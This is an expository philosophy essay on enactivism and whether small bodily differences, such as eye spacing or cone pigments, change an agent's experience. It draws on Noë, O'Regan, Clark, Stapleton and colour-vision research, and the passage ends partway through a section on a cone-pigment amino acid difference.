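# Enactivism and the claim that small changes in the body change an agent's experience of the world

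## What enactivism says about bodies and experience

Enactivism is the view in philosophy and cognitive science that cognition is something a living creature does with its body. Enactivists think perceiving is an activity, more like cycling than receiving a picture, and that a creature brings forth the world it experiences through this activity. The neuroscientist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which drew on biology, Buddhist philosophy and phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. They held that a creature's experience depends on the particular senses and ways of moving that its body has. A stronger claim that has grown out of theirs, the small-changes claim, is that even a small difference in body makes a difference to an agent's experience of the world. If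 this is true, and if what an agent means depends on what it experiences, then an agent with a different body may not mean what humans mean even when it uses the same words.

### The picture that Varela, Thompson and Rosch rejected

In the mid-1980s, when work on the book began, most cognitive scientists pictured the mind as a computer. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017) describe the analogy in *Introduction*, the opening paper of a journal issue on the varieties of enactivism. A computer takes in meagre input from a keyboard or a simple sensor, passes through a series of structured inner states according to fixed rules, and produces an output that suits its task. Cognitivists thought that people do much the same, with far more complicated inner states, and that these states can play this role because they stand for things outside. In a blog post, *The Enactive Approach*, Thompson explains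 that he and his co-authors used "representation" in this sense to mean a structure inside the system that has meaning because it corresponds to objects or states of affairs that exist independently of the system.

On this view, the world's features are already fixed, and the mind copies the relevant ones. The body delivers the input and carries out the commands. Two creatures with quite different bodies could then have the same mental life if they had the same inner states.

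Varela, Thompson and Rosch propose instead that perception consists in perceptually guided action, and that cognitive structures emerge from the recurrent sensorimotor patterns that let perception guide action. The first claim describes a loop in which a creature's movement changes what reaches its senses, and that change guides its next movement. The philosopher Alva Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, gives the example of a blind person who gradually perceives a cluttered space by skilfully tapping a way around it. According to the second claim, repeating such loops builds up stable habits and stable ways of sorting things into kinds.

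The book uses the robots of Rodney Brooks, an engineer at MIT, as an illustration. The best known, Herbert, moved around the laboratories, scanned surfaces for empty drink cans and carried them to a bin. Brooks built it from simple subsystems, most of which linked a sensor to one behaviour, and wired them so that each could inhibit others. Herbert had no central model of the building.

In the discussion under Thompson's post, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objected that this does not dispense with representation. He argued that nobody denies the loop between sensing and moving, that the brain manages the loop with an internal model of the body and its surroundings, and that the robots that came after Brooks's use the best representations their builders can give them. Thompson accepted that cells in the eye and brain fire in step with features of a stimulus, but he said that this is not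 yet meaning, and that no one has a rigorous account of how such firing comes to have meaning. Piccinini thought such an account was available, based on the job a neural state has in guiding the organism, and they did not settle the matter. The claim that small changes in the body change experience does not depend on who is right, because someone who believes in internal models can grant that different eyes and limbs would lead a brain to build a different model.

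### What "embodied" means

The 1991 book defines "embodied" in two parts, and the reference article *Embodied cognition* reproduces both. First, cognition depends on the sorts of experience that come from having a body with sensorimotor capacities, meaning capacities to sense and to move. Second, those capacities exist within "a more encompassing biological, psychological and cultural context". Writers who want to stress the body often quote only the first part, but the second matters a lot when comparing bodies. A person with an unusual body usually grows up among the same objects, tools and speakers as everyone else, so the definition does not justify inferring a person's experience from anatomy alone.

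Varela, Thompson and Rosch use the term structural coupling for the history of interaction in which a creature and its surroundings shape each other. One of their examples is the honeybee, which sees ultraviolet light that many flowers reflect in patterns. On their account, neither the patterns nor the bees' ability to detect them came first. The two evolved together, because plants do better when pollinators find them and bees do better when they find food. In their words, a creature's world "is enacted by that organism's history of structural coupling". The example supports the general thesis rather well, but the coupling took place between whole lineages over evolutionary time. It shows how different species could come to live in different worlds, but leaves open how much one animal's experience would change if one feature of its body changed. The same is true of the book's most detailed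 example, colour vision across species.

### Three kinds of enactivist

Ward and colleagues sort the enactivists who came after 1991 into three overlapping groups, which they label autopoietic, sensorimotor and radical. The groups disagree about what experience requires, and so about which agents could have it.

Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo are the leading autopoietic enactivists, though neither much likes the label. "Autopoiesis" means self-production, and they hold that the principles that organise minds are enriched versions of those that organise life. Their key notion is autonomy. Their handbook chapter, *The Enactive Approach*, defines an autonomous system by two conditions. It must be operationally closed, meaning that each process in the network helps make another possible and depends on others in turn. It must also be precarious, meaning that each process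 would stop or run down without the network. A living cell meets both conditions. Its membrane keeps the chemicals inside close enough together to react, and the reactions supply the material that repairs the membrane.

A system like this can fail, so conditions can be better or worse for it. Many such systems regulate themselves accordingly, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. Di Paolo and Thompson call this sense-making, meaning activity in relation to norms that come from the system's own need to keep going. Sucrose exists independently of living things, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. They argue that computer models can approximate autonomy without having it.

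The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* points out that the term "sense-making" does not occur in the 1991 book, although the idea of autonomy does. Sense-making is also not the same thing as experience. The encyclopedia quotes the enactivist Mog Stapleton, who denies that her view implies that bacteria experience the value of their food. Autopoietic enactivists admit they have not finished explaining how to get from a cell's interactions with sugar to a person's experience of a sweet taste.

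Sensorimotor enactivists, chiefly Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan, have the narrower aim of explaining the character of perceptual experience. They do this with sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. When you press a sponge, for example, it yields, and what you feel under your fingers changes in a characteristic way. For O'Regan and Noë, to feel the sponge as soft is to have a practical grasp of what pressing and squeezing will do. This grasp is know-how, like a cyclist's, and the perceiver need not be able to put it into words. O'Regan and Noë explain the difference between the senses in the same way. Turning the head, for instance, changes what reaches the eyes in one way and what reaches the ears in another.

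Metabolism plays no part in this account. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) argue in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism* that perceptual capacities and their expression in behaviour are enough to explain perceptual consciousness, and that self-production matters only in so far as it affects those capacities. On their view, a missile guidance system has a sensing capacity because it adjusts to the movements of its target, but it is not a perceiver because it can use that capacity in hardly any situations. Full-blown consciousness also requires that the agent can use what it senses in planning, thought and, for typical human adults, speech. A machine might in principle do all this, and O'Regan accepts that a machine without biological life could be conscious. An autopoietic enactivist would first require the machine to be autonomous in the demanding sense described above.

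Radical enactivists, led by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, assume less than either group. In *Knowing what?*, Hutto (2005) charged O'Regan and Noë with conservatism, arguing that if perceivers must know the laws that link movement to sensation, the theory still relies on the inner rules of cognitivism. Hutto and Myin hold that basic perception has no content, meaning that it makes no claim about the world that could be true or false. In their view, content comes later, with language and shared social practices. They also doubt that simple organisms create meanings in the way that talk of sense-making suggests. Noë replied, in *The enactive approach* (2021), that this leaves animals with bare sensations, when they plainly can find out where nuts are hidden. Hutto and Myin still agree with their rivals on the point that matters most here, that bodily activity is part of basic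 cognition.

### Two ways to depend on a body

The phrase "part of what it is" refers to constitutive dependence, which is stronger than causal dependence. Thompson (2018) distinguishes the two in a review of Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*. Cognition depends causally on the body if the body plays a significant causal role in it, and constitutively if the body is a proper part of it. Degenaar and O'Regan illustrate the difference with a stone bridge. Builders may need a scaffold to put up the bridge, but the scaffold, unlike the stones, is not part of it.

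Almost everyone accepts that experience depends causally on the body, since without eyes there would ordinarily be no seeing. If the dependence is only causal, some other cause might produce the same experience. On a constitutive claim, however, certain bodily activity is part of what an experience is, so an agent incapable of that activity cannot have that same experience.

Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, illustrates the idea with a straight line. When the eyes move along a straight line, the stimulation they receive stays the same, whereas along a curved line it changes. The psychologist James Gibson, whose theory of perception is closely related to enactivism, thought that a moving animal picks up patterns that already exist in the light. On Thompson's reading of the sensorimotor theory, the pattern instead belongs to the loop of movement and stimulation,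 so the perceiver's movements help make it what it is, and what counts as straight depends in part on how the perceiver moves. But any eye that could sweep along the line would seem to meet the same regularity, whatever its size or the number of muscles that turn it. A great many different bodies may therefore satisfy a constitutive dependence on bodily activity equally well.

### A world, or only an experience of it

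The phrase "bringing forth a world" has troubled readers since 1991, Noë among them. In his 2004 book *Action in Perception*, he held that our biological natures give us a particular mode of access to the world but do not create the world. In 2021 he wrote, "We make experience, not the world," but added that experience is something we do in situations, and that by doing it we help make those situations what they are. To that extent, he was now inclined to agree with Varela and Thompson.

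Thompson replies that by "world" he means the surroundings as they show up and matter to a perceiver, not the universe as physicists describe it, which has no foreground or background. He sees no way to separate a world in this sense from the experience of it. Following Di Paolo, he adds that creatures also bring forth worlds materially, when they build nests and dams, wear trails or change the soil, and then live with the results. Piccinini had suspected idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds. Thompson denies this, again using the example of the bacterium, which does not determine the chemistry of sucrose but does make sucrose something to swim towards.

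Noë's and Thompson's views are now fairly close. In Noë's earlier formulation, perceivers with different bodies have different access to one world, while in Thompson's they have different worlds within one physical universe. On either view, a bee and a gardener can be dealing with the same flower.

### From dependence to small changes

Varela, Thompson and Rosch argue that experience depends on the body, and enactivists since then have mostly understood the dependence as constitutive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) draws the implication that only a creature with certain features, such as eyes, hands, legs and skills, can have certain kinds of cognitive capacity. That implication concerns broad kinds of body. The small-changes claim goes further, holding that even slight bodily differences affect experience. Noë moved in that direction when he inferred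 that a creature must have a body like ours to perceive as humans do, though he left vague how similar it must be.

Even if experience depends on the body, whether causally or constitutively, it does not follow that small changes in the body change experience. Degenaar and O'Regan imagine an exact duplicate of a conscious being, except that its toenails do not grow. They say its perceptual consciousness would still be a duplicate of the original's. Hardly anyone would disagree, so anyone defending the claim about small changes has to explain which small bodily differences, unlike toenail growth, do affect experience, and why.

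## The argument that a slightly different body means a different experience

Sensorimotor enactivists have an answer to the toenail example. On their view, a bodily difference affects perceptual experience when it alters the sensorimotor contingencies. Toenails make next to no difference to these, whereas the curve of the retina, the distance between the eyes and the speed of eye movements all do. This criterion turns the small-changes claim into the conclusion of an argument:

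1. Perceiving consists in exercising practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies.
2. Which contingencies a perceiver can come to know depends on its body.
3. So a perceiver with a different body knows different contingencies.
4. So a perceiver with a different body has a different experience.

Noë (2004) argued that if perceiving consists partly in bodily skills, only a creature with a body that allows those skills could perceive in that way. He concluded, "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours." The argument matters to more than one branch of enactivism, since Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity*, also set out to build on the sensorimotor work.

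As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. The contingencies may depend on the body even if some bodily differences don't change them. And even if two perceivers know slightly different contingencies, we still need to know how much two exercises of such knowledge can differ and still count as the same. Two cyclists with legs of different lengths push the pedals differently, but in an ordinary sense they have the same skill.

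Depending on how one fills these gaps, the claim comes in three strengths. The weakest is that large bodily differences change experience, so that a creature with no eyes does not experience a room as a sighted person does. A stronger version is that some small differences matter too, in which case someone has to find out which. The strongest is that every difference that changes the contingencies matters, however slight. The dispute is over the two stronger versions, since hardly anyone denies the weakest. In *Pressing the Flesh*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2008) treats something close to the weakest as too obvious to be interesting, granting that creatures with very different bodies will tend not to think quite the same things as humans in the same circumstances.

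### Noë's own illustrations

Noë directed his inference against a doctrine he associates with the vision scientist David Marr. Marr separated the procedure by which a system sees from the hardware that carries it out, and held that different hardware could carry out the same procedure. Noë replies that a description of the procedure may have to mention eyes and hands. In an example he takes from the roboticist Dana Ballard, a person reaching for a cup doesn't need to work out where it is in the room. They can fix their eyes on the cup, and the instruction to the arm can then be, in effect, to reach for whatever the eyes are looking at. A creature that cannot point its gaze could not follow this instruction. This is a good reason to doubt that seeing is independent of the body, but the same instruction works for people with long arms and short ones, so the example supports only the weakest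 claim.

Noë's other example is an aeroplane taking off. The front of the cabin seems to a passenger to rise in the visual field, although the passenger tilts with the plane and nothing moves relative to the eyes. The balance organs in the inner ear detect the tilt, which changes how the cabin looks. Noë concludes that visual experience depends on idiosyncratic features of our sensory organisation. Clark objects that the example gives no sign that the experience constitutively depends on the balance organs, because they influence how the cabin looks but some other cause might produce the same look.

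Clark seems to be right about that, but small changes in the body could change experience even if experience does not constitutively depend on the body. If passengers' balance organs differ a little in sensitivity, the cabin may look a little different to different passengers, even if the organs merely cause it to look tilted.

### The straight line

The most detailed support for steps 2 and 3 comes from O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They start by observing that nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as visual rather than auditory. They compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out which instrument is which by pressing buttons and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë therefore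 tell the senses apart by their contingencies. Some of the contingencies of vision come from the visual apparatus and some from the objects.

Suppose you look at the middle of a long horizontal line. Because the retina is curved like the inside of a ball, the image of the line falls along an arc that runs across it like an equator. If you look at a point above the line, the image moves to a different arc, which would be a curve if you could flatten the retina out. While you look straight at the line, the activity in your visual cortex forms a band that is thick in the middle and tapers towards the ends. When you look above the line, the band becomes thin and banana-shaped and carries little information about colour, because the receptors that respond to colour are concentrated in the centre of the retina. These changes depend on the structure of the visual system, so a creature with a flat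 retina, or with evenly spread receptors, would undergo different changes.

Moving your eyes along a straight line leaves the stimulation unchanged, and Thompson uses this regularity to illustrate constitutive dependence. O'Regan and Noë attribute it to the line's shape, since a straight line slid along its own length coincides with itself. The regularity would hold even if the retina were corrugated, making the image wiggly, or if the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled.

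If seeing a line as straight consists in grasping that moving the eyes along it leaves the stimulation unchanged, creatures with very different eyes can all see it as straight, and the theory gives a reason to expect agreement between bodies. The argument for difference therefore has to rely on the sensorimotor contingencies that come from the visual apparatus. O'Regan and Noë link these with sensation, as distinct from the perception of objects and their properties, and hold that they too contribute to what seeing is like. So a creature with a corrugated retina might agree with us about which lines are straight, while looking at them felt different. The dispute is over whether it must feel different.

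Clark doubts that a slightly different body means a different experience. He thinks O'Regan and Noë have described how brains like ours may encode the information that a line is straight, which is a claim about implementation. A different creature might have the same experience through different sensorimotor knowledge. He adds that nothing O'Regan and Noë write suggests they would accept this weaker reading.

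### Eyes set a little closer together

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro reaches a conclusion like Noë's without relying on the sensorimotor theory. In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), he argues against what he calls body-neutrality, the idea that the characteristics of a body make no difference to the kind of mind its owner has. When people move their heads, near objects shift across the view more than far ones, which helps people tell which objects are nearer. Shapiro counts these head movements as part of the process of seeing, just as much as the brain's computations are. He also argues that the procedures human brains use to work out relative depth would fail in a creature with differently arranged eyes. He infers from such facts that an organism with a non-human body will have non-human vision and hearing.

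Depth perception makes a good test because one can put numbers on it. Take two points, one slightly behind the other. Let *d* be their average distance from the viewer, Δ*d* the gap in depth between them and *a* the distance between the viewer's eyes. The lines of sight from the two eyes to a point meet there at an angle, which is slightly smaller for the farther point. The difference between the two angles is called binocular disparity, and it is roughly

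*a* · Δ*d* / *d*²

in radians. Suppose the points are 1 m away on average and 5 cm apart in depth. For someone whose eyes are 6.3 cm apart, the disparity is about 0.00315 radians, or 10.8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). For someone whose eyes are 6.0 cm apart, it is 0.00300 radians, or 10.3 arcminutes. A 3 mm difference between two faces has changed the contingency by about 5 per cent, and the proportion is the same at every distance.

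The gap would also look 5 per cent shallower to the person with the closer-set eyes if both brains converted disparity into depth in the same way. A conversion suited to eyes 6.3 cm apart, applied to a disparity of 10.3 arcminutes at a known distance of 1 m, would give a gap of 4.8 cm. But the person with closer-set eyes has had a lifetime of reaching for things to acquire a conversion that suits those eyes, and that conversion would give 5 cm. Clark makes the general point that the brain's procedures can take the fixed relation between the two eyes for granted without having to represent it. If each brain has adjusted to its own eye spacing, the two people may well see the same depth.

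Such an adjustment cannot restore information that the eyes never supplied. Suppose that both people can just detect a disparity of 20 arcseconds, and that each looks at two posts about 10 m away. The formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 15.4 cm for the person whose eyes are 6.3 cm apart and about 16.2 cm for the person whose eyes are 6.0 cm apart. If one post stands 16 cm behind the other, the first person can see from disparity alone that the posts are at different distances, and the second cannot. Either could find out by moving their head, but at that moment they see the posts differently because of a 3 mm difference in eye spacing. This is a reason to accept that some small differences matter, even if compensation is usually very good.

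The boldest claim, that any change in the body changes experience, is less convincing. Widening the gap between the eyes by a hundredth of a millimetre would change the disparity of the two points 1 m away by about a tenth of an arcsecond, which is too small for anyone to detect. The sensorimotor contingency has changed according to the formula, but it is hard to see what could make the experience change with it.

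O'Regan and Noë give the example of people putting on glasses with a new prescription. Things seem to distort for a while as the wearers move their heads, because each movement now shifts the image by an unfamiliar amount. The distortion passes, although the glasses still shift the image by the new amount. The wearer notices a mismatch between the new contingencies and the ones they had mastered. Two people who have always had slightly different eyes have no such mismatch to notice, so the oddness of a change in one person's body does not show that people with settled bodily differences have different experiences.

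### Compensation, and differences that never register

Clark thinks the claim that human vision needs a human body conflates three claims. The first is only that the brain's procedures make use of the body, which is true. The second is that a creature needs eyes arranged like ours to make the discriminations we make, which he considers false. The third is that any other arrangement would change the felt quality of depth, which somehow belongs to using two eyes a certain distance apart. To argue against the second, he imagines FLICKER, a creature with a single eye that darts from one side of its face to the other. With suitable processing afterwards, FLICKER could run the same depth procedure as a human, much as a fast computer that does one thing at a time can imitate one that does many things at once.

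Clark has two objections to the claim about felt quality, which is the one that matters for experience. Later processing in the brain may compensate for a difference at the senses, so that two differently built creatures have the same experience. Or it may sort incoming signals too coarsely to register the difference. Both are possible for the eyes, the first for the 3 mm and the second for the hundredth of a millimetre. The objections undercut the inference from a difference in contingencies to a difference in experience, but they do not prove that experiences are ever exactly the same across different bodies. That has to be discovered case by case.

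These objections rest on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does within a system, whatever the system is made of. Clark defends a version he calls extended functionalism, on which the system can include the body and objects outside it. He draws on an experiment in which Ballard and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People looked back at the pattern far more often than one might expect, often both before and after picking up a block. When a program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice. They seemed to remember one fact at a time, a colour or a position, and look back for the next instead of memorising more of the pattern.

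If what matters is the work a system does, it should not matter much which part of the system does it. Clark imagines an accountant, Ada, who adds long columns of figures by jotting down intermediate results and glancing back at them. Adder, a snakelike creature on a touch-sensitive screen, follows the same procedure by wriggling to make symbols appear and reading them by touch. Odder also follows it, but does in its head some of the steps that Ada and Adder do outside theirs. Clark sees no reason why the three should differ in any mental state related to accounting. He argues that Shapiro wrongly moves from the true premise that bodies take part in mental processes to the conclusion that the same mental state requires the same body.

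This works well for accounting, but accounting is a favourable case, since few people think that a sum has a distinctive feel. Clark acknowledges that one could accept his point about accountants and still insist that body shape affects conscious experience. He thinks it unlikely that every bodily detail does so, because experience presents a world to act in and reason about, and it can do that while being sensitive to only some features of the contingencies. That is a plausible view of what experience is for, but it doesn't show that finer details never affect experience.

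He concedes that, for experiences of orientation, location and presence, bodily dispositions are plausibly part of the experience itself. It is hard to imagine hearing a sound as coming from the left without knowing which way to turn towards it, or, in an example he takes from the philosopher Rick Grush, hearing a siren as pulsating while being unable to nod or tap in time with it. For a similar reason, he doubts that a creature could see the world upside down if it acted, planned and imagined without difficulty. He takes research on remotely controlled equipment to suggest that people's sense of being in a place depends on whether their movements change what they sense and whether they can act on what they find there.

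Even here, only the disposition has to match. A creature could turn towards a sound by swivelling its neck, its whole body or a set of wheels, and Clark finds no reason to think that the same spatial experience requires the same overall body. His concession supports the enactivist idea that movement is part of some experiences, but it gives very little support to the claim that small differences in bodies change those experiences.

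### The charge of chauvinism

Clark had raised part of this objection earlier, in a commentary written with the philosopher Josefa Toribio and published together with O'Regan and Noë's article. They asked readers to imagine a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Some of its contingencies would differ from ours, and its experiences might arrive sooner, but Clark and Toribio admitted they did not know how to settle whether anything would seem different to it. They saw no reason to assume that something must, and pointed out that no one can detect some physical differences between colours. They suggested that the use of vision in memory, reasoning and planning may filter out much of the low-level detail. They called the assumption that every such detail shows up in experience "sensorimotor chauvinism", since it would rule out in advance that anyone built differently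 could experience the world as we do.

O'Regan and Noë answered that whether a different body means a different experience depends on how finely one compares two perceivers. Described coarsely, seeing with the eyes and using a device that turns camera images into touches on the skin follow many of the same laws, so they are willing to call the second a kind of vision. Creatures with radically different bodies can therefore have experiences that are alike to an important degree. When the two activities are described finely, they differ, and O'Regan and Noë accept that the experiences differ too. Noë later gave the same reply and added that if a creature needed a body exactly like ours to see at all, different human beings would not share the sense of sight, which he considered an undesirable result.

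The reply rules out the kind of chauvinism that would deny sight to anyone with an unusual body, but it does not settle whether the being with faster eyes has a different experience. On that question, O'Regan and Noë side with the boldest claim. They write that two systems with the same knowledge of contingencies "all the way down" must have bodies that are identical all the way down, "at least in relevant respects". The significance of this claim depends on which respects are relevant. If they are the ones that change the contingencies, the claim is substantive, but nobody has shown that each of them changes experience. If they are the ones that change experience, the claim is trivially true. According to Clark, Noë told him that nobody could have the very same experience without the same underlying sensorimotor exercise. Clark replied that this may be so, but that he could not see why it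 must be, or how anyone could know it yet.

The argument that a slightly different body means a different experience requires that perceivers with the same experience have the same sensorimotor knowledge. This is easily confused with the converse claim, that perceivers with the same sensorimotor knowledge have the same experience. The converse leaves open the possibility that different knowledge could produce the same experience, just as following the same recipe might guarantee the same cake, but a different recipe could still produce an identical one. The philosopher Ned Block argued that O'Regan and Noë's theory implies that systems with the same experience must share the same relations between input and output. O'Regan and Noë agreed, but restated the point as "Same knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, then same experience", which is the converse claim.

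Enactivists can argue that any difference in skilful activity is a difference in experience, because they hold that the activity is the experience. But the argument depends on how finely one should describe the activity. If two pianists play the same sonata on pianos with slightly different key mechanisms, whether they have done the same thing depends on whether one describes the sonata or the pressure of each finger.

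Critics have also erred on this point. Sá Pereira, de Souza Filho and Barcellos (2023), in *Brain Patterns Shaping Embodied Activities of Their Bodily Limbs*, describe the core of enactivism as the claim that differences in sensory experience entail differences in bodily activity. They then argue that activity cannot be constitutive of experience, because activity can vary without experience varying. But this is compatible with the claim they started from, since several different activities could amount to the same experience. Their premise, if true, would instead refute the boldest form of the small-changes claim.

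The case of the Brazilian pianist João Carlos Martins bears more directly on step 3. After injuries and a tumour, surgeons cut the nerve connections between his brain and his hands, and he became a conductor. Sá Pereira and colleagues argue that he still knows how to play the piano but cannot do it. If they are right, a change in the body need not immediately change what a person knows how to do. O'Regan and Noë accept something similar about paralysed people who once had some control over their visual input. So a change in the body may change a person's experience only after they have learned to use the changed body, or not at all if they keep relying on what they learned before.

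### Why fine detail might still matter

Clark's objections assume that we can describe a body's contribution in fairly general terms and then have something else make it. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton argues that this may be much harder than it looks. According to her view, which she calls proper embodiment, at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to cognition and consciousness, including details that most theorists dismiss as mere implementation.

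Part of Stapleton's argument concerns interoception, the sense of one's own physiological state, which includes signals from the gut and other organs and, on a broad definition, pain and temperature. In a model by the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar, the brain makes a quick guess about what a person is seeing and then fills in the details from past experience, and signals from inside the body influence this process from the earliest stages of vision. If the model is correct, two people with the same eyes and limbs could see things differently because their hormones or heartbeats differed. Stapleton grants that this would not by itself show that the organs are indispensable, because something else might supply equivalent signals.

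As evidence that the details matter, she cites machines that engineers evolved rather than designed. Brain cells communicate partly through gases such as nitric oxide, which drift through the tissue instead of travelling along connections. In 2002 Smith and colleagues compared ordinary artificial neural networks with ones that imitated this process. The networks controlled robots that had to find a white triangle in a black-walled arena while avoiding a white square, and the researchers bred the best performers over many generations. The networks with simulated gas succeeded in fewer generations, apparently because they were easier to tune to their surroundings. Both kinds ended up with timing mechanisms that did the same job.

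The other machine was a chip whose internal connections can be rewired. In 1997 Adrian Thompson let an evolutionary process configure one, testing each version on the physical chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was built for digital logic, but the evolved circuit exploited the chip's physical quirks instead of using its logic gates to do logic. Some cells had no connection to the main part of the circuit, yet the circuit stopped working when Thompson disabled them. The same circuit might not work on another chip. If brains evolved in the same opportunistic way, small physical differences between them could matter in ways that a tidy functional description would not capture.

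Thompson's chip is a counterexample to the assumption that low-level differences never affect how a whole system behaves. But neither the chip nor the gas networks are evidence about experience, and the gas networks partly support Clark, since two different mechanisms reached the same performance. A living body also changes constantly as cells die and tissues grow, so an experience that depended on every bodily detail as delicately as Thompson's circuit depended on its physical details would be unlikely to stay the same from one week to the next.

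Stapleton does not think her view is chauvinist either. She calls it "nanofunctionalism" and allows that other materials could in principle carry out the same functions, provided they match the body at a much finer grain than functionalists usually require. Her disagreement with Clark is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both think that what counts is what a part does, but she thinks that much more of the body contributes, and that an artificial system would have to reproduce some of that contribution before it could think as we do.

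## Colour vision in different eyes

Some of the best evidence about small bodily differences comes from colour vision, the main example in *The Embodied Mind*, because researchers can measure both the difference in the eye and the difference in what people see. Varela, Thompson and Rosch used the example to argue more broadly that colour is neither a ready-made feature of the world nor something the mind projects onto it. *Ways of coloring* (Thompson, Palacios and Varela, 1992) develops this argument most fully, drawing on the eyes of fish, birds, insects and monkeys.

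### Cones and metamers

People see colour with cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina. Most people have three kinds, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Each kind responds to a broad band of wavelengths, so a single cone cannot distinguish a dim light at its best wavelength from a brighter light at a worse one. The visual system tells such lights apart by comparing the responses of different kinds of cone.

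The eye therefore reduces any light to three numbers, one for each kind of cone. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same if they produce the same three numbers, and colour scientists call such lights metamers. For example, a mixture of red and green light can be a metamer of pure yellow light with a wavelength of 589 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and screens produce yellow in much this way. Surfaces can be metamers too. A jacket and trousers may match under a shop's lamps and clash in daylight, because they reflect light differently but give the same three numbers under the lamps.

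Trichromats have three kinds of cone and need three adjustable lights to match any other light. Dichromats, who include people with the more severe kinds of red-green colour blindness, need only two, and their colours fill a space of two dimensions instead of three.

### Neither in the object nor in the head

Thompson and his co-authors argued against two views of colour. Objectivists such as the philosopher David Hilbert hold that a surface's colour is its reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength, so surfaces have their colours whether or not anyone looks at them. Subjectivists such as the philosopher C. L. Hardin hold that nothing outside the body is coloured, and that colour experiences are states of the nervous system.

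Metamers already make trouble for objectivism, because surfaces with many different reflectances can look exactly the same shade. Hilbert's answer is that words like "red" pick out broad kinds of reflectance, which are arbitrary from a physicist's point of view and interest us only because of the way our eyes work. Against this, Thompson and colleagues used an argument about hue that they took largely from Hardin:

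1. Anything with a colour, other than black, white and grey, has a hue.
2. Every hue is either unique, like a yellow with no trace of red or green, or a blend, like orange, which always looks both reddish and yellowish.
3. So if colours are physical properties of light or surfaces, those properties must also divide into unique ones and blends.
4. Wavelengths and reflectances do not divide in this way.
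5. So colours are not physical properties that light or surfaces have independently of perceivers.

Although 600 nm light looks orange, nothing in its physics makes it a blend of two other colours, so step 4 is hard to dispute. An objectivist can instead reject step 3 and say that the division belongs to our experience of colours, not to the colours themselves. Thompson and colleagues objected that this replaces vision science's concept of colour with a new one, and they saw no motive for doing so. The dispute is still open. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, thought the most popular view among colour scientists might be that no physical object is coloured. Watkins and Shech (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Color*, defend objective colours but call their view a minority opinion.

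Colour vision in other animals strengthens the case against objectivism. Squirrels and rabbits are dichromats. Honeybees are trichromats, but their range extends into the ultraviolet. Goldfish and turtles seem to have four-dimensional colour vision. Part of the evidence comes from testing how well animals distinguish neighbouring wavelengths, which they do best where the response of one kind of receptor gives way to that of another. Humans do best near 470 and 580 nm, which fits three kinds of cone. Goldfish do best at three places and pigeons at four, near 390, 450, 540 and 600 nm. Thompson and colleagues inferred that pigeons might have five-dimensional colour vision, though nobody had done the five-light matching experiment that would settle it. Biologists now generally think birds have four dimensions.

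An animal whose colour vision has an extra dimension can make a further kind of distinction, not just see finer shades of the colours that humans see. A four-dimensional colour space cannot be flattened into a three-dimensional one without losing some distinctions, and there is no single correct way to flatten it. Thompson and colleagues call such colour spaces incommensurable. They speculate that a goldfish might have a third pair of opposite hues besides red-green and yellow-blue, and might therefore see blends of three basic hues, where humans see blends of two at most. A flower reflects the same light whichever animal is looking, so they conclude that the animal helps to determine what the colours are.

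Animals use colour for more than detecting the reflectance of surfaces. Pigeons may steer by the gradient of ultraviolet light across clear sky when clouds hide the sun, and the colour of daylight can indicate the weather and the time of day. These uses count against an objectivist who might say that these visual systems all have the job of detecting reflectance and that some do it better than others. The philosopher Mohan Matthen, who took this view, had to treat the blue of the sky as a normal misperception, since the sky has no surface. Thompson (1995), in *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content*, argues more generally that the differences among animals do not converge on any single property of the environment.

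The case against subjectivism is that the nervous system alone does not explain why an animal sees the colours it does. Many deep-sea fish have a single visual pigment, most sensitive between 470 and 490 nm, whereas some fish that produce their own light have a pigment suited to that light. Goldfish colour vision appears to have four dimensions in moderate light and three in dimmer light. Fruits, feathers and scales, like the flowers that bees visit, owe their colours partly to the animals that see them. Thompson and colleagues reject both objectivism and subjectivism, which they compare to the chicken and the egg. Objectivists hold that the world comes first and casts its image on the perceiver, while subjectivists hold that the perceiver comes first and projects a world. Thompson and colleagues argue instead that animal and environment have shaped each other, and that colour is a property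 of the resulting environment.

The case against subjectivism is less convincing than the case against objectivism, because Hardin can accept all the biology. The evolution of an eye may explain why its owner sees certain colours even if those colours are states of the brain. The claim that small changes in the body change experience does not depend on which view is right. An objectivist can say that a goldfish detects properties of surfaces that humans miss, and a subjectivist can say that its brain has states that ours lacks, but both can accept that different eyes bring different experiences of colour.

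Squirrel monkeys allow a narrower comparison than the one between goldfish and humans. All the males are dichromats, while about three-quarters of the females are trichromats. Monkeys with much the same limbs, living in the same forest, have colour spaces with different numbers of dimensions because their cone pigments differ.

### A change of one amino acid

People with normal colour vision differ by much less than this. Some have the amino acid serine at position 180 of the protein in their L-cone pigment, and others have alanine. Merbs and Nathans (1992) made both versions in cultured cells and found that the serine version absorbed light best at 556.7 nm and the alanine version at 552.4 nm. The difference estimated from living eyes is nearer 3 nm. Winderickx and colleagues (1992) found serine in 62 per cent of a group of men with normal colour vision and alanine in the other 38 per cent.

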